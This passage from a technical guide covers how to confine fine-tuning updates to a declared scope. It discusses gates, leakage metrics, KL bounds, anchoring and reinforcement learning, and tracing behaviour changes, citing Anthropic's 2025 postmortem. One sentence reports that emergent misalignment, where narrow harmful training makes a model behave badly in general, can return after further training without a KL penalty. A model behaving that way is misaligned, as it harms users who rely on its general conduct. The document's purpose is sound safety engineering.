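Both methods work better on some models than on others. On GPT-OSS-20B, both usually failed on paraphrases, possibly because a reworded prompt activates different experts, which the edit didn't change. Gu and colleagues had reported a paraphrase score of 94.1% for MoEEdit on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but Maksimov and colleagues measured 86.5%. In Cai and colleagues' tests on LongCat-Flash-Lite, MoEEdit reduced locality sharply.

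Some models, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also have a shared expert that runs for every token, so routing does not limit which tokens an edit to that expert can affect.

### Using a router to limit scope

The experts in these models rarely correspond to a scope that an operator would write down, such as "questions about Acme". For that, the operator can keep the incumbent $f_0$, put the update in a separate component, and add a gate $c$ that decides which inputs the component receives:

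$$f(x) = \begin{cases} f_1(x) & \text{if } c(x) = 1 \\ f_0(x) & \text{if } c(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $f_1$ is the updated model. Every input that the gate turns away gets the incumbent's answer.

SERAC (2022), an early version of this design, leaves the original model unchanged and stores the edits in a list. A classifier estimates whether a new input falls within the scope of any stored edit. If it does, SERAC passes the input and the matching edit to a separate, smaller model. Otherwise the original model answers.

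WISE (2024) puts the gate inside the model. It copies one feed-forward matrix and writes the edits into the copy, called the side memory. For each input, it compares the outputs of the two matrices and uses the copy only if they differ by more than a threshold. Training increases this difference for edited prompts and reduces it for unrelated ones.

The separate component can also be an adapter. *COMPASS* (Flynn, 2026) trains one adapter for each language on a shared, frozen base model. Each adapter's training set includes examples from other languages on topics that users ask about but the existing data cover poorly. A continual version monitors incoming requests and retrains an adapter when the topics shift. If a language detector chooses the adapter, the operator can retrain the Spanish adapter without affecting requests that the detector labels as Japanese. But the detector does not separate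 topics within a language, so an update meant for Spanish tax questions can also change the answers to Spanish medical questions.

### Hard switches and soft mixing

A router can also blend its components instead of switching between them. Blending all three experts in the earlier example gives them weights of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. Raising the second score by 0.2 changes the weights to 0.43, 0.47 and 0.10, so the output changes gradually. However, every component then affects every input. Expert 3 has a tenth of the weight in this example, so updating it would affect even inputs it matches poorly.

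Vaidya, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Queryable LoRA*, mix the corrections inside a low-rank adapter. Their change to each weight matrix is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,(I + gS)\,A$$

where $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $r$ have the same meaning as in ordinary LoRA, $I$ is the identity matrix and $g$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. $S$ is a weighted average of small matrices that all layers share. A router picks the best few for each input and sets their weights, using the current internal vector, a summary of earlier layers and, optionally, a written instruction. Because it keeps only a few, the mixing is not entirely soft, and a small change in scores can still swap one matrix for another.

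This design doesn't limit scope. If $g$ were zero, the formula would give ordinary LoRA, not the unmodified model. The router adjusts the correction for each input, but it isn't designed to turn the adapter off.

Routing networks fit better when different inputs need different corrections. Vaidya and colleagues trained small transformers on nine artificial functions and then adapted them to altered versions. On the function where their method helped most, its average test error was 2.2, compared with 64.5 for LoRA and 12.8 for the next-best method. On several others, the methods were nearly equal. These tests measured accuracy on the new task but not leakage, so they don't help an operator choose between soft mixing and a hard gate to limit an edit's scope.

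### What a gate costs

Usama and Qadir measured how much a hard gate reduces an update's intended change. They described each update's scope in words and used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether each input fell within it. Only accepted inputs went to the updated model, so the update could not affect the rejected ones. However, the judge accepted only 63–77% of the in-scope inputs, which would have removed 10–25% of the intended change. This loss was generally smaller than the share of in-scope inputs the judge missed, which suggests that the update mattered less for those inputs.

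The figure of zero leakage treats every input the judge accepts as in scope. If the judge accepts a question about contract law as medical, the medical update can change the answer, and the operator would still call that leakage. Usama and Qadir show that the share of all inputs that are outside the intended scope and get changed answers is at most the sum of two shares: inputs the gate rejects but whose answers change anyway, and inputs the gate wrongly accepts.

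Suppose a judge recognises 70% of medical questions, which make up 18.4% of the test data, and accepts 18.4% of all questions. It then misses medical questions equal to 5.5% of the total and wrongly accepts the same number of non-medical ones, which is 6.8% of all non-medical questions. Without a gate, the medical adapter changed 9.9% of Qwen's non-medical decisions and 22.1% of its medical ones. If it changes the wrongly accepted questions at a rate between these two, the judge would reduce leakage from 9.9% to roughly 0.7–1.5% of non-medical decisions.

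A better gate would probably preserve more of the intended change. The judge was a small general-purpose model with a one-line prompt, and Usama and Qadir didn't compare it with a router trained for the task. A gate also adds computing time because it has to examine every request.

### When the gate is wrong

If the gate rejects an in-scope input, the user gets the old behaviour. This may be acceptable for a change in tone, but after an urgent safety fix, the original problem remains for anyone whose wording the gate doesn't recognise. It can also make a conversation inconsistent. The question "Who runs Acme?" passes the gate and gets the new name. The follow-up "How long has she had the job?" doesn't mention Acme, so a gate that reads only the latest message sends it to the unedited model, which still associates the company with her predecessor.

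If the gate accepts an out-of-scope input, the updated component answers a question it may never have been trained or tested on. This is worse when the component is a small separate model, as in SERAC, than when it is a light adapter on the incumbent. Anchoring the update reduces the damage, because the updated model then behaves much like the incumbent on ordinary inputs.

The operator can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the gate's threshold. A low threshold suits a safety fix, where missing an input is harmful, and a high one suits a cosmetic change. The errors also add up over many updates. If 20 gates each wrongly accept a different 1% of inputs, a fifth of all inputs go to the wrong component. Scopes can overlap, so the operator needs a rule for inputs that more than one gate accepts.

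### What to log

To review a routing decision later, an operator needs a record of:

- the exact text that the gate read, including any earlier messages and any truncation
- the versions of the gate, its prompt, the incumbent and the updated component
- the gate's score and the threshold in force at the time
- the scores of any other components that could have received the input
- the component that produced the answer, including any fallback after an error

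With soft mixing, the operator has to record the weights instead of a single choice. Full records are much harder to keep for routing inside a mixture-of-experts model. A model with 48 mixture-of-experts layers and 8 experts per token makes 384,000 selections for every 1,000 tokens, or about 384 KB at one byte each, far more than the text itself. Recording selections for a sample of requests and saving enough information to rerun the others takes less storage. However, a rerun can select different experts when two scores are nearly tied, because numerical noise may change their order.

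The log records how the gate routed each input, but not whether the routing was correct. Someone has to check a sample of inputs against the written scope, including inputs the gate rejected. If the sample held only accepted inputs, the operator would find those wrongly accepted but never those wrongly rejected. Running both models on part of the sample also shows which routing errors changed the answer.

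## Setting the scope of an update and keeping it there

The operator can train an update to change the model's behavior only on the inputs it is meant for, and then serve it to everyone. This avoids the need for a gate, which would exclude some of those inputs. Checking whether the training worked requires a written scope and a way to count the changes outside it.

### Declaring the scope before training

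Usama and Qadir call the written scope a declared change envelope. It consists of a set of inputs, $E$, and a fixed rule for deciding whether an input belongs to $E$. The rule can be a category label (such as "news-topic classification"), a written description that a named model applies to each input, or a score with a fixed cut-off.

The developer writes the envelope before training and publishes a hash of it. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing even one word gives a different string. Anyone who later receives the full text can recompute the hash and confirm that the developer hasn't altered the scope. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, the hashed text included the type of update, the rule, the scope in words and the name of the judging model.

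Without this step, an operator could always report zero leakage by listing every input whose decision changed during training and calling that list the scope. A milder mistake, and an easier one to make, is to widen the scope after seeing the results. For example, if the update that files technology stories under business also changes answers about contract law, an operator might decide that the scope was really "news and law". Because both scopes are drawn to fit the changes, neither is evidence that the operator controlled them.

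Publishing a hash of the envelope, the set of inputs declared in scope, leaves two loopholes. An operator who declares every input in scope gets zero leakage, so the leakage figure means little without the size of the envelope. An operator could also publish hashes of twenty different envelopes and reveal only the one that gave the best result. Allowing only one hash per update would prevent this.

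### Working out the leakage

The definitions below follow Usama and Qadir.

- The **footprint** is the set of inputs on which the candidate and the incumbent make different decisions. Its share of all inputs is $\phi$.
- The **envelope mass**, $m$, is the share of all inputs that lie inside the envelope.
- The **in-scope change rate**, $\lambda_{\text{in}}$, is the share of inputs inside the envelope whose decision changes.
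- The **leakage**, $\lambda$, is the share of inputs outside the envelope whose decision changes.
- The **containment**, $\kappa$, is the share of the footprint that lies inside the envelope.

They are related by

$$\phi = m\lambda_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\lambda, \qquad \kappa = \frac{m\lambda_{\text{in}}}{\phi}$$

When Qwen2.5-7B learned to classify science and technology stories as business, 8.9% of inputs were in scope ($m$). Decisions changed on 23.7% of those inputs ($\lambda_{\text{in}}$) and on 21.8% of the rest ($\lambda$). Out of 1,000 inputs, that means 21 of the 89 in scope change, as do 199 of the 911 out of scope. Only about a tenth of the 220 changes are therefore in scope.

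The formula also shows why a limit on the total number of changes doesn't work. Even with no leakage, this update would change 2.1% of decisions, so a 2% limit would reject it. A limit on $\lambda$ alone avoids this. The operator can measure $\lambda$ without knowing the right answers, by running both models on the same inputs and comparing their decisions.

### How far ordinary updates leak

Usama and Qadir studied leakage using 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science, common sense, film reviews and news. They counted the option letter a model gave the highest probability as its decision. They set aside 30% of the questions to represent traffic seen before the update and measured leakage only on the rest.

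Each of the three main updates used a rank-16 adapter and 2,000 training examples. The medical update trained the model on exam questions, and the legal update trained it on questions about court rulings. The policy update changed how the model files news stories. In the table, "intended change" is the gain in accuracy for the medical and legal updates. For the policy update, it is the increase in the share of science and technology stories filed under business.

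| Model and update | Envelope mass | Intended change (points) | In-scope decisions changed | Leakage | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 18.4% | 2.2 | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, legal | 11.1% | 8.1 | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, policy | 8.9% | 82.7 | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 18.4% | 1.3 | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 11.1% | 8.8 | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
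| Llama-3.1-8B, policy | 8.9% | 83.1 | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

Numerical noise explains little of this, since the unchanged models' answers differed between runs on less than 1% of questions. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, leaked about as much or more, with rates of 9.0% for the medical update on Qwen, 17.4% on Llama, and 34.1% for the policy update on Qwen.

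These were small updates trained for an experiment, but public models show a similar pattern. Usama and Qadir compared ten published fine-tunes of the same two models with their originals and found that 6–14% of decisions had changed. One of the largest changes, 14.1%, came from a model adapted to Russian, although the test questions were in English.

### A shortcut in the training data

The policy figures partly result from a flaw that Usama and Qadir found in their own training data. The news questions always listed the topics in the same order, with business as option C and science and technology as option D. A model can therefore satisfy every training example by learning to answer C instead of D, without learning anything about news. Between 82% and 84% of the changed decisions outside the scope moved to C, and none moved to D. Accuracy outside the scope fell by about 11 points.

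Shuffling the options in each training example eliminated the loss of accuracy and left the intended change about the same. Leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama. The lower figures are fairer estimates of what a rule-like update does. But if the in-scope change rate stayed at 23.7%, more than three quarters of Qwen's changed decisions would still be outside the scope.

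An operator could easily make the same mistake with, for example, a form whose fields always come in the same order. Counting the answers the model has switched to takes minutes and would have revealed the mistake in this case.

### Which inputs change

Usama and Qadir found that how closely an out-of-scope question resembled medicine did little to predict whether a medical update would affect it. They ranked the out-of-scope questions by how likely each was to change, using either a model that read the description of the scope or a measure of similarity to the training examples. They scored each ranking by AUROC, the chance that it places a randomly chosen changed question above a randomly chosen unchanged one. The two methods scored 0.42–0.58, where guessing gives 0.5.

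The incumbent's near-ties were a much better guide to which decisions would change, with 0.86–0.91 for the medical and legal updates. If an update moves the log-probability of every option by at most 0.1 nats, the gap between the top two can shrink by at most 0.2, so the decision can change only if the gap was 0.2 or less. With two options, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. A mild medical update is therefore more likely to change the answer to a contract question that the incumbent nearly answered differently than to a medical question it was sure about. In the experiment, 50–60% of near-ties changed, compared with 0.1–0.4% of decisions where the gap was above 8 nats.

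Many updates therefore change the same fragile decisions. For each medical or legal update, 74–85% of the out-of-scope decisions it changed had also changed in at least two other models. Unlike those updates, the policy update also overwrote confident answers, and near-ties predicted its changes less well (0.64).

The best forecast came from a pilot run. Usama and Qadir trained a shortened version of the update, with a quarter of the steps and a different random seed, and fitted a simple classifier to the decisions it changed. The classifier scored 0.85–0.96 on seven of eight combinations of update and model. An operator could honestly declare the predicted region as the envelope, because the prediction is made before the real training starts. But to keep leakage down to 5%, the operator would have to declare 19–40% of all traffic in scope, which few customers would accept for a change to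 news filing.

### How far a model has to move to change a decision

Near-ties change first because a small shift in probability is enough to reverse them. The KL divergence between the incumbent and the candidate on an input limits how large a gap the update can reverse. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the incumbent's and the candidate's probabilities, and let $g$ be the gap between the incumbent's two most probable options.

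1. Suppose the decision changes from option $i$ to option $j$. The incumbent preferred $i$ by at least $g$, so $p_0(i) - p_0(j) \geq g$. The candidate prefers $j$, so $p_1(j) \geq p_1(i)$.
2. The probability of $i$ must have fallen, or that of $j$ risen, by enough to close the gap. The two movements together come to at least $g$.
3. The total variation between two distributions is half the sum of all the absolute differences, $\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p_0(y) - p_1(y)|$. It is therefore at least $g/2$.
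4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives $\mathrm{KL} \geq 2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \parallel p_1) \geq \frac{g^2}{2}$$

If the incumbent assigns two options probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, then $g = 0.8$ and the lower bound on the divergence needed to change the decision is 0.32 nats. The true minimum is 0.37 nats, reached when the candidate assigns both options 0.5. When the incumbent's two options are nearly tied, a much smaller divergence can change the decision.

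Leakage therefore can't exceed the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the KL divergence is at least $g^2/2$, however the developer trained the update. But a large divergence doesn't always mean that the decision changed, because a candidate can raise the probability of the leading option from 0.6 to 0.95 and still choose that option.

Usama and Qadir then compared leakage with KL divergence across 256 trained variants, covering six models and every type of update they tried. The rank correlation between leakage and the average KL divergence on out-of-scope inputs was 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The limit from $g^2/2$ was typically about twice the actual leakage and never more than 4.6 times as large. For variants with less than 6% leakage, the limit had a rank correlation of 0.89 with leakage, compared with 0.74 for the average KL divergence.

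Developers can use this limit before running a full test. On the questions set aside before training, it was below 10% for 99 variants, and 93 of those went on to leak less than 5%.

Independent evidence comes from compressed models, which store their weights less precisely or leave some out. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared compressed models with their originals and found that KL divergence correlated with the number of answers that switched between right and wrong. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured this relationship in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. For a given model and set of texts, the share of changed decisions grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so four times the divergence meant about twice as many changes. Across different models and texts, the share of changed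 decisions at the same divergence varied by up to a factor of four.

The reason is that people report an average. Suppose one candidate has a divergence of 0.04 on every input, and another has 0.4 on a tenth of inputs and zero on the rest. Both average 0.04, but the average square root is 0.2 for the first and 0.063 for the second, so the first would change about three times as many decisions. Total variation doesn't have this problem, and in Felicio's data it was close to the actual share of changed decisions (the median ratio was 1.05). An operator can reasonably use average KL divergence to compare candidates for the same model on the same traffic, but shouldn't reuse a threshold from another model. Compression disturbs a model in a fairly generic way, so total variation may be a less exact guide for an update that teaches a rule.

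### The usual ways to reduce leakage

Most common remedies limit something other than the change on out-of-scope inputs. Usama and Qadir tried them on the medical and policy updates. Each cell below gives the intended change in points, followed by the leakage.

| Method | Qwen, medical | Qwen, policy | Llama, medical | Llama, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 2.2 / 9.9% | 82.7 / 21.8% | 1.3 / 15.9% | 83.1 / 30.5% |
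| Best of nine learning rates and training lengths | 0.6 / 4.2% | 81.5 / 12.1% | 1.1 / 7.3% | 83.1 / 23.5% |
| Adapter at half strength | 3.2 / 7.0% | 79.9 / 8.1% | 1.5 / 10.9% | 78.0 / 14.9% |
| Adapter at quarter strength | 2.5 / 4.8% | 35.8 / 4.4% | 1.2 / 6.6% | 45.3 / 7.5% |
| Penalty on the size of the weight change | 3.5 / 6.7% | 81.5 / 10.8% | 1.5 / 13.5% | 82.3 / 20.4% |
| Replay of 1,000 old questions | 2.3 / 6.5% | 83.9 / 6.6% | not tested | not tested |
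| KL penalty on general chat text | 1.9 / 8.4% | 83.9 / 19.8% | 2.3 / 13.4% | 84.6 / 30.0% |
| KL penalty on the training prompts | 2.1 / 5.3% | 80.3 / 4.5% | 1.5 / 4.2% | 81.9 / 7.5% |
| Anchoring, $\beta = 1$ | 2.2 / 3.3% | 84.3 / 1.6% | 2.5 / 5.2% | 83.9 / 2.7% |
| Anchoring, $\beta = 10$ | 2.0 / 1.4% | 82.3 / 1.1% | 2.0 / 2.5% | 83.5 / 2.0% |

An operator can scale the adapter down by changing only the constant $s$. At half strength, the policy update kept nearly all of its intended change, and leakage fell by more than half. At quarter strength, the update lost most of its intended change on Qwen and nearly half on Llama.

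Replay mixes old prompts and the deployed model's answers to them into the training data. The theoretical analysis in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models old and new behaviour as two separate clusters of outputs. Supervised training on new data alone eventually moves all the probability to the new cluster. If a fifth of the training data is old, the best-fitting model keeps a fifth of its probability on the old cluster. Replay therefore preserves old behaviour only in proportion to the old data's share of the training set, at least in this simplified setting.

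The penalty on the training prompts came closest to anchoring. It keeps the candidate close to the incumbent on the inputs the update is meant to affect, especially those the incumbent already got right. When Usama and Qadir made the penalty ten times stronger, leakage fell further, but the policy change shrank to 2.4 points on Qwen and disappeared on Llama.

This seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting on old ones, but they compared methods that did not penalise that divergence. The divergence can be a good indicator of how much a model has changed overall and still be a poor thing to penalise, because training can then reduce it without reducing the change on other inputs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* argues that a penalty on current prompts prevents forgetting only if the new inputs are close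 enough to the old ones, and proves a limit on forgetting based on the divergence on old inputs. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from a similar limit. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and lost performance across its models and datasets, so the link is also looser in practice than in theory.

### Anchoring to the incumbent

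Anchoring penalises the change on ordinary prompts directly. The developer collects a set $\mathcal{A}$ of prompts like those the deployed model receives, and trains with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{A}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{f_0}(\cdot \mid x) \parallel p_{f_\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the new examples, and the second is the average divergence from the incumbent $f_0$ on the anchor prompts, weighted by $\beta$. In each training step, Usama and Qadir used 16 new examples and 16 anchor prompts. They ran the incumbent on the anchor prompts by switching the adapter off, then compared its probabilities with the updated model's at the point where the model outputs a letter. The anchor prompts need no labels because the incumbent's probabilities serve as the target.

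Suppose the incumbent assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two options on a contract question, and the model in training assigns 0.5 to each. The divergence is 0.08 nats. If it were this large on every anchor prompt, the penalty at $\beta = 10$ would add 0.82 to the loss, which equals the loss on a new example when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.44.

Researchers have long used versions of this idea to reduce unnecessary changes between model releases and to protect unrelated facts during editing. Usama and Qadir add a measurement of how well it contains an update. In their table, anchoring cut leakage by a factor of three or more while keeping the policy change intact. With the shuffled policy data, which avoids the shortcut about letters, it cut leakage from 7.9% to 1.8% on Qwen and from 11.4% to 2.8% on Llama.

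The anchored medical, legal and policy updates were also retrained with new random seeds and tested on 11,951 questions not used during development. With a suitable $\beta$, leakage was 1.3–3.2%, and all six combinations of update and model passed a statistical test for leakage below 5%.

### What the anchor prompts have to look like

Surprisingly, the anchor prompts don't have to lie outside the scope. Anchoring on all traffic gave about the same leakage and kept the policy change. This is probably because science and technology stories make up only around 2% of all traffic, so only a few anchor prompts counteract the update that every training example reinforces.

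The format of the anchors matters much more. Multiple-choice questions from other datasets worked nearly as well as questions from the test pool, with leakage of 1.8–6.7% compared with 1.6–5.2%, while general chat text hardly helped. Topic mattered a little: when the anchors covered only half of the domains, leakage on the other half was 0.9–2.2% in seven of eight runs at $\beta = 10$, and 5.5% in the eighth.

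Anchoring on multiple-choice questions gives weaker protection when users ask questions in other forms. When the models wrote out their answers to the same multiple-choice questions, ordinary updates changed 9.1–35.2% of answers, while anchored updates changed 1.6–3.4%. But on short factual questions with no options, the medical update changed the substance of 46.5% of Qwen's answers without anchoring and 20.1% with it. Adding anchor prompts in that form reduced this to 16.9%, compared with 5.2% when the unchanged model was rerun. In open-ended chat, the unchanged models' answers differed between runs so often that no update could pass.

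Multiple-choice tests can also miss changes in how a model writes. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined models after edits to individual facts. Answer probabilities on standard personality tests moved by only about 0.015 on average, but comparing the models' written responses on one set of prompts confirmed an average of 41 systematic differences.

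### What anchoring costs

Anchoring can remove part of a small gain. On all 6,277 medical questions in the pool, the ordinary adapter improved Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, while the anchored ones improved it by 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring did not reduce Llama's gain, but that gain was only about 1 point with the ordinary adapter. Large changes, such as the policy rule, remained after anchoring.

Anchoring also slows training. Usama and Qadir report that full fine-tuning on one high-end GPU took 2.3–2.7 minutes without anchoring, 6.4–7.1 minutes with 16 anchor prompts per step and 21–23 minutes with 64. These updates used only 2,000 examples, but if the ratio held for a larger update, anchoring could turn a two-hour training run into one of five hours or more. An operator who wants to release a new checkpoint every five hours would then have no time left for testing.

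### Full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Leakage from full fine-tuning depends heavily on the learning rate. The table gives leakage in percent, with two random seeds for each reinforcement-learning row. Those rows use GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Method | Qwen, medical | Qwen, policy | Llama, medical | Llama, policy |
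|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, rate $10^{-6}$ | 6.1 | 15.4 | 12.8 | 22.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, rate $10^{-5}$ | 12.7 | 38.3 | 24.1 | 71.0 |
| Anchored, rate $10^{-5}$ | 12.2 | 14.4 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Anchored, rate $10^{-6}$, 64 anchors per step | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 5.0, 7.4 | 19.7, 8.6 | 13.8, 10.9 | 27.3, 19.2 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on training prompts 25 times stronger | 2.8, 3.2 | 2.1, 6.8 | 5.0, 5.3 | 8.3, 24.4 |
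| GRPO, anchored | 2.2, 2.3 | 1.5, 1.2 | 4.3, 3.8 | 2.0, 2.0 |

Full fine-tuning leaked less than an ordinary adapter at the lower learning rate, but more on every update at the higher one. Anchoring did little for the medical update at the higher rate because training never reduced the divergence on the anchor prompts, however large $\beta$ was. A developer should watch that divergence during training and lower the learning rate if it stays high. At the lower rate, anchoring worked well but reduced Qwen's medical gain from 3.0 points to 1.0.

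GRPO leaked less than supervised training of the same adapter in all eight matched runs. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning forgets less, which they traced to training on the model's own outputs. They compared four methods, and the two that sampled outputs from the current model changed it less for the same accuracy than the two that used fixed data. This held whether or not the methods also penalised wrong answers.

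A small example shows why sampling helps. Suppose the incumbent gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last two are correct. Keeping only correct samples raises their probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which preserves their ratio. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the incumbent's. The divergence from the new model to the old one is 0.69 nats, compared with 1.61 nats after supervised training on a dataset that happens to contain only the third answer.

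This advantage is greatest when a task has many good answers. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, each prompt had a single rewarded letter, which may be why GRPO still leaked so much. GRPO's results also varied widely between seeds. Strengthening the penalty on the training prompts was unreliable. It halved the policy change with one seed but left 24.4% leakage on Llama with the other.

They also trained models to solve school-level maths problems step by step, rewarding them for the right final number. Without anchoring, this leaked only 0.8–2.0% on multiple-choice questions for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but these models could already solve most of the problems and hardly improved. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its maths score by 8.1 points, leaked 3.4%, and changed the substance of 36.3% of its answers to unrelated factual questions. With both multiple-choice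 and free-form anchor prompts, that share fell to 12.3%, and the maths score rose by 9.1 points.

### Larger models and a weaker result on Mistral

Leakage after the medical update fell somewhat with model size, from 15.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 8.4–9.9% at 7 billion, 7.5–8.0% at 32 billion and 6.9–7.5% at 72 billion. Leakage after the policy update showed no steady trend and was higher at 72 billion (13.8–15.1%) than at 32 billion, so an operator can't rely on size alone to keep a rule-like update in its scope. Anchoring reduced leakage at 72 billion to 2.5–2.8% for the medical update and 1.5–1.7% for the policy update, while preserving most of the medical gain and nearly all of the policy change.

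On Mistral-7B, leakage with ordinary adapters was 17.0% for one update and 33.0% for the other, and anchoring reduced this only to 10.9% and 9.5%. A larger $\beta$ and four times as many anchor prompts had little effect. Lowering the learning rate helped more, giving 6.6% and 4.2%, but neither update reliably passed the test for leakage below 5%. Usama and Qadir used one seed for Mistral and don't explain the difference. This difference is a reason to test anchoring on each new base model before relying on it.

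### Leakage over a series of updates

Small leaks can add up. If an input lies outside the scope of every update so far and its decision has changed since the original model, at least one of the updates must have leaked on it. The share of such inputs is therefore at most the sum of the leaks:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-m_t)\,\lambda_t$$

Here $m_t$ and $\lambda_t$ are the envelope mass and leakage of update $t$. If each update leaks up to 5% of all traffic, this guarantee is worthless after 20 updates, or about four days at one release every five hours.

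Actual drift can be much smaller, because updates often disturb the same fragile decisions. Usama and Qadir applied the medical, legal and policy updates and a batch of factual edits one after another. Without anchoring, 19.0% of all decisions on Qwen and 41.1% on Llama had changed outside every declared scope. Anchoring each update to the model just before it reduced these figures to 4.3% and 5.8%. A developer could also anchor every update to the original model to prevent slow drift, but this would tend to undo earlier updates unless the anchor prompts excluded those updates' scopes.

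Every update in the series needs the KL penalty. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that the penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task starts to behave badly in general, but that a little further training without the penalty brings the bad behavior back.

### Confining what a model learns to chosen parameters

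*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) instead uses masks to control which parameters a training example can change. Training normally computes a change to every parameter for each example. The developer multiplies these changes by a mask so that, for instance, texts about biology can alter only one block of the network. Deleting that block later removes much of what the model learned from those texts.

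*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used an improved version of gradient routing to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Training took 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge. Relearning the biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after a method that removes knowledge from a finished model.

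Masks serve a different purpose from anchoring. They determine which parameters learn from an example, but not which inputs those parameters affect. An ordinary adapter confines an update to its own parameters, but the update still affects unrelated inputs. To limit scope, the operator would also have to activate those parameters only for the intended inputs, which again requires a gate. Masks seem more useful for making an update easy to remove, if the developer plans for this before training. Usama and Qadir didn't compare anchoring with methods that isolate parameters, so it is unclear whether combining the two would reduce leakage further.

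### Whether anchoring removes useful changes

Leakage includes improvements as well as damage. The ordinary medical update raised Qwen's accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points, perhaps because practice with exam questions helps on other exams, and anchoring removes this benefit. One could object that an operator who anchors every update spends resources to prevent such improvements.

Usama and Qadir reply that this is deliberate. Leakage measures where an update had an effect, and the operator needs a separate test to tell whether the changes were good. New errors also offset much of the lost benefit, since about 4.4% of the out-of-scope answers went from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. An operator who wants the improvement can declare a wider scope, train without anchoring inside it and test the result there.

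This is a good reply for an operator who has promised customers that only one thing will change. It is less convincing for an update meant to improve a model's reasoning in general, because that update has no narrow scope to declare and holding it to 5% leakage would defeat its purpose.

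## Finding out which update caused a change in behaviour

Even a well-anchored update changes a few percent of decisions outside its scope, so an operator who releases several updates a day will eventually get complaints that no single release obviously explains. In the earlier example, an operator corrects some medical facts (update A) and makes the model's tone more confident (update B). The model might then start citing clauses that don't exist when it answers questions about contracts.

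When a deployed model's behaviour changes, the operator should first check that the weights are responsible. If they are, the operator may want to know which update caused the change, which training examples in that update taught the new behaviour, and which change inside the model produces it. Once the operator knows the update, they can withdraw it, or if they can identify the examples, retrain on the rest. Knowing the internal change can help them predict where else the behaviour will appear.

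### Causes outside the weights

A single strange answer is weak evidence that an update changed a model's behaviour, because the same weights can give different answers. This can happen if someone edits the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a search tool starts returning different pages, or the servers have a fault. Answers also vary by chance, because models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. Usama and Qadir found that changing only how a server groups requests into batches altered the substance of 11–21% of a model's replies in open-ended chat.

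Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a long search for the causes of a change in behaviour. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers. The company eventually found three overlapping faults in its infrastructure.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent short requests to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers on 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour | New routing from 4 September |
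| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler bug, exposed by new code for choosing tokens | 25 or 26 August | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Rollback on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

The reports seemed contradictory because the faults affected different models and platforms at different rates. If a user's request reached the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message, while others noticed nothing. Complaints spiked on 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly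 because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The latest change isn't always the root cause of a failure, as the compiler bug shows. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem. The following August, engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. This triggered the failure by exposing a deeper, older bug that the workaround had been hiding.

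An operator can test for serving faults by running both the old and the new weights on the production servers and on a separate, trusted server. If both sets of weights fail in production and neither fails on the trusted server, the update is probably not the cause. Rare faults take many requests to detect. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the operator needs to send about 370 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Those requests also have to reach servers independently, so sending 370 messages in one conversation would not be enough.

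### Switching updates on and off

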